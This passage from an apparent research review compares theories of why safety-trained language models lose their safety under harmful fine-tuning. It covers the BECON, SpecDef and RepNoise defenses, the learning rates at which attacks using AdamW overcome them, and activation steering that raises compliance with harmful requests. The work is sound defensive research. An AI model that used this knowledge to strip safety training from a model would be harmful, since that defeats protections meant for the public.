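In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen and colleagues take up the same question as SpecDef but reach a different answer. Earlier work tried to slow harmful training by increasing the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a high condition number isn't enough, because the usual formula gives only a worst case. Harmful training can still be fast if the gradients on harmful data are large near the released weights. A resistant model should therefore also sit on a plateau, where those gradients are small.

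Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(100u^2 + v^2)$, which has a condition number of 100 everywhere. With a learning rate of 0.01, training that starts at $(u, v) = (1, 0)$ reaches the minimum in one step. Training that starts at $(0, 1)$ takes about 35 steps to halve the loss. The gradient norm is 100 at the first point and 1 at the second, so the starting point matters as much as the curvature.

Their defense, BECON, has a separate term for each idea, and they tested the terms individually. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on math problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in and measured the percentage of answers that a classifier flagged:

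| Training before release | Flagged answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.94% |
| With the condition-number term | 20.13% |
| With the plateau term | 10.40% |
| With both | 3.72% |

The plateau term produced most of the resistance, as the theory predicts, but perhaps for a different reason. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas attackers usually use an optimizer such as AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. If all the harmful gradients became ten times smaller, AdamW would take almost the same steps. Nguyen and colleagues used AdamW for their attacks on open weights, so small gradients alone probably don't explain the resistance they found there.

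That resistance also depended heavily on the learning rate. The share of flagged answers rose from 1.00% at 10⁻⁵ to 47.93% at 10⁻⁴. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

The rival account isn't yet a single theory, because the defenses change the loss surface in different ways. SpecDef makes it very steep in a few directions, BECON searches for small gradients, and RepNoise may have worked by lowering curvature. Each can defeat an attack at some learning rates, but an attacker can often choose another. Springer and colleagues don't propose such a defense, but their overlap score implies that the attacker's data matters as well. Only SpecDef holds the activations fixed. BECON trains on refusals and harmful answers, which presumably changes the activations too, so its results can't show that resistance depends on the loss surface rather than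 on separability.

### Whether a richer measure would do better

The best reply for the separability account is that a probe is a crude measure of the activations, and a richer one might still track fragility where a probe can't.

The models that Jiang and colleagues constructed give this reply some support. Their probe used activations averaged over the answer, so it missed a signal of harmfulness at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. At that token, the altered models' activations lay close to those of an openly harmful model in the middle layers and returned to the safe side only near the output. When the researchers copied these models' middle-layer activations on harmful prompts into the original models, compliance rose from 0–13% to 17–55%.

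Small targeted changes to the activations also produced harmful answers to more requests in the altered models (54% to 86%) than in the originals (3% to 48%), while random changes of the same size had little effect. However, this experiment measures more than geometry, because it also tests how the later layers respond when an activation moves.

The measure that worked places a model's activations on harmful prompts between those of the original model and those of a harmful copy. It doesn't use harmless prompts, so it isn't separability in the usual sense either. It also requires training the harmful copy first, and it is unclear whether it would help with ordinary models. Among four safety-trained models released by other developers, only Qwen2.5-7B was clearly more sensitive to a push in the harmful direction than to a random one, complying with 16 of 60 requests under the harmful push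 and 8 under the random one. A measure like the Geometric Fragility Score, which also uses the last token of the prompt, might have flagged the altered models, and that would be easy to check.

The reply is much harder to defend for SpecDef. The rescaled model has the same residual stream as the original on every prompt, so any score computed from the residual stream is the same for both, even if it uses a better probe, another layer or more directions.

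In the two-weight model, such a score leaves out the gradient for $b$. If the error is $e$, the gradient for $a$ is $e \cdot bx$, the error times the inner activation, while the gradient for $b$ is $e \cdot ax$, which depends on the later weight, $a$. With $(a, b) = (100, 0.01)$, nearly all the curvature comes from the gradient for $b$. A measure that included this gradient would distinguish the two versions, but it would no longer measure activations alone.

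The two accounts overlap. In any linear layer, the gradient for the weights is the product of the incoming activation and an error signal from the later layers. Springer and colleagues prove that if safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions of activation space, there are also few sensitive directions in weight space. Activation geometry could thus influence fragility by shaping the loss surface. If so, a measure of separability might predict fragility fairly well among models with similar weights and training.

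The RepNoise models that differed only in their random seed would be good for testing this, since one resisted the strongest attack and two didn't. For each model, one could measure $d$ at the end of the prompt, the size of the gradients on harmful answers and the largest curvature, and then count the steps to compliance at several learning rates. If the resistant model differed only in its gradients or curvature, separability would explain little of the difference in resistance. If $d$ differed too, rescaling the resistant model as Rosati and colleagues did would show whether its resistance could disappear while $d$ at release stayed the same.
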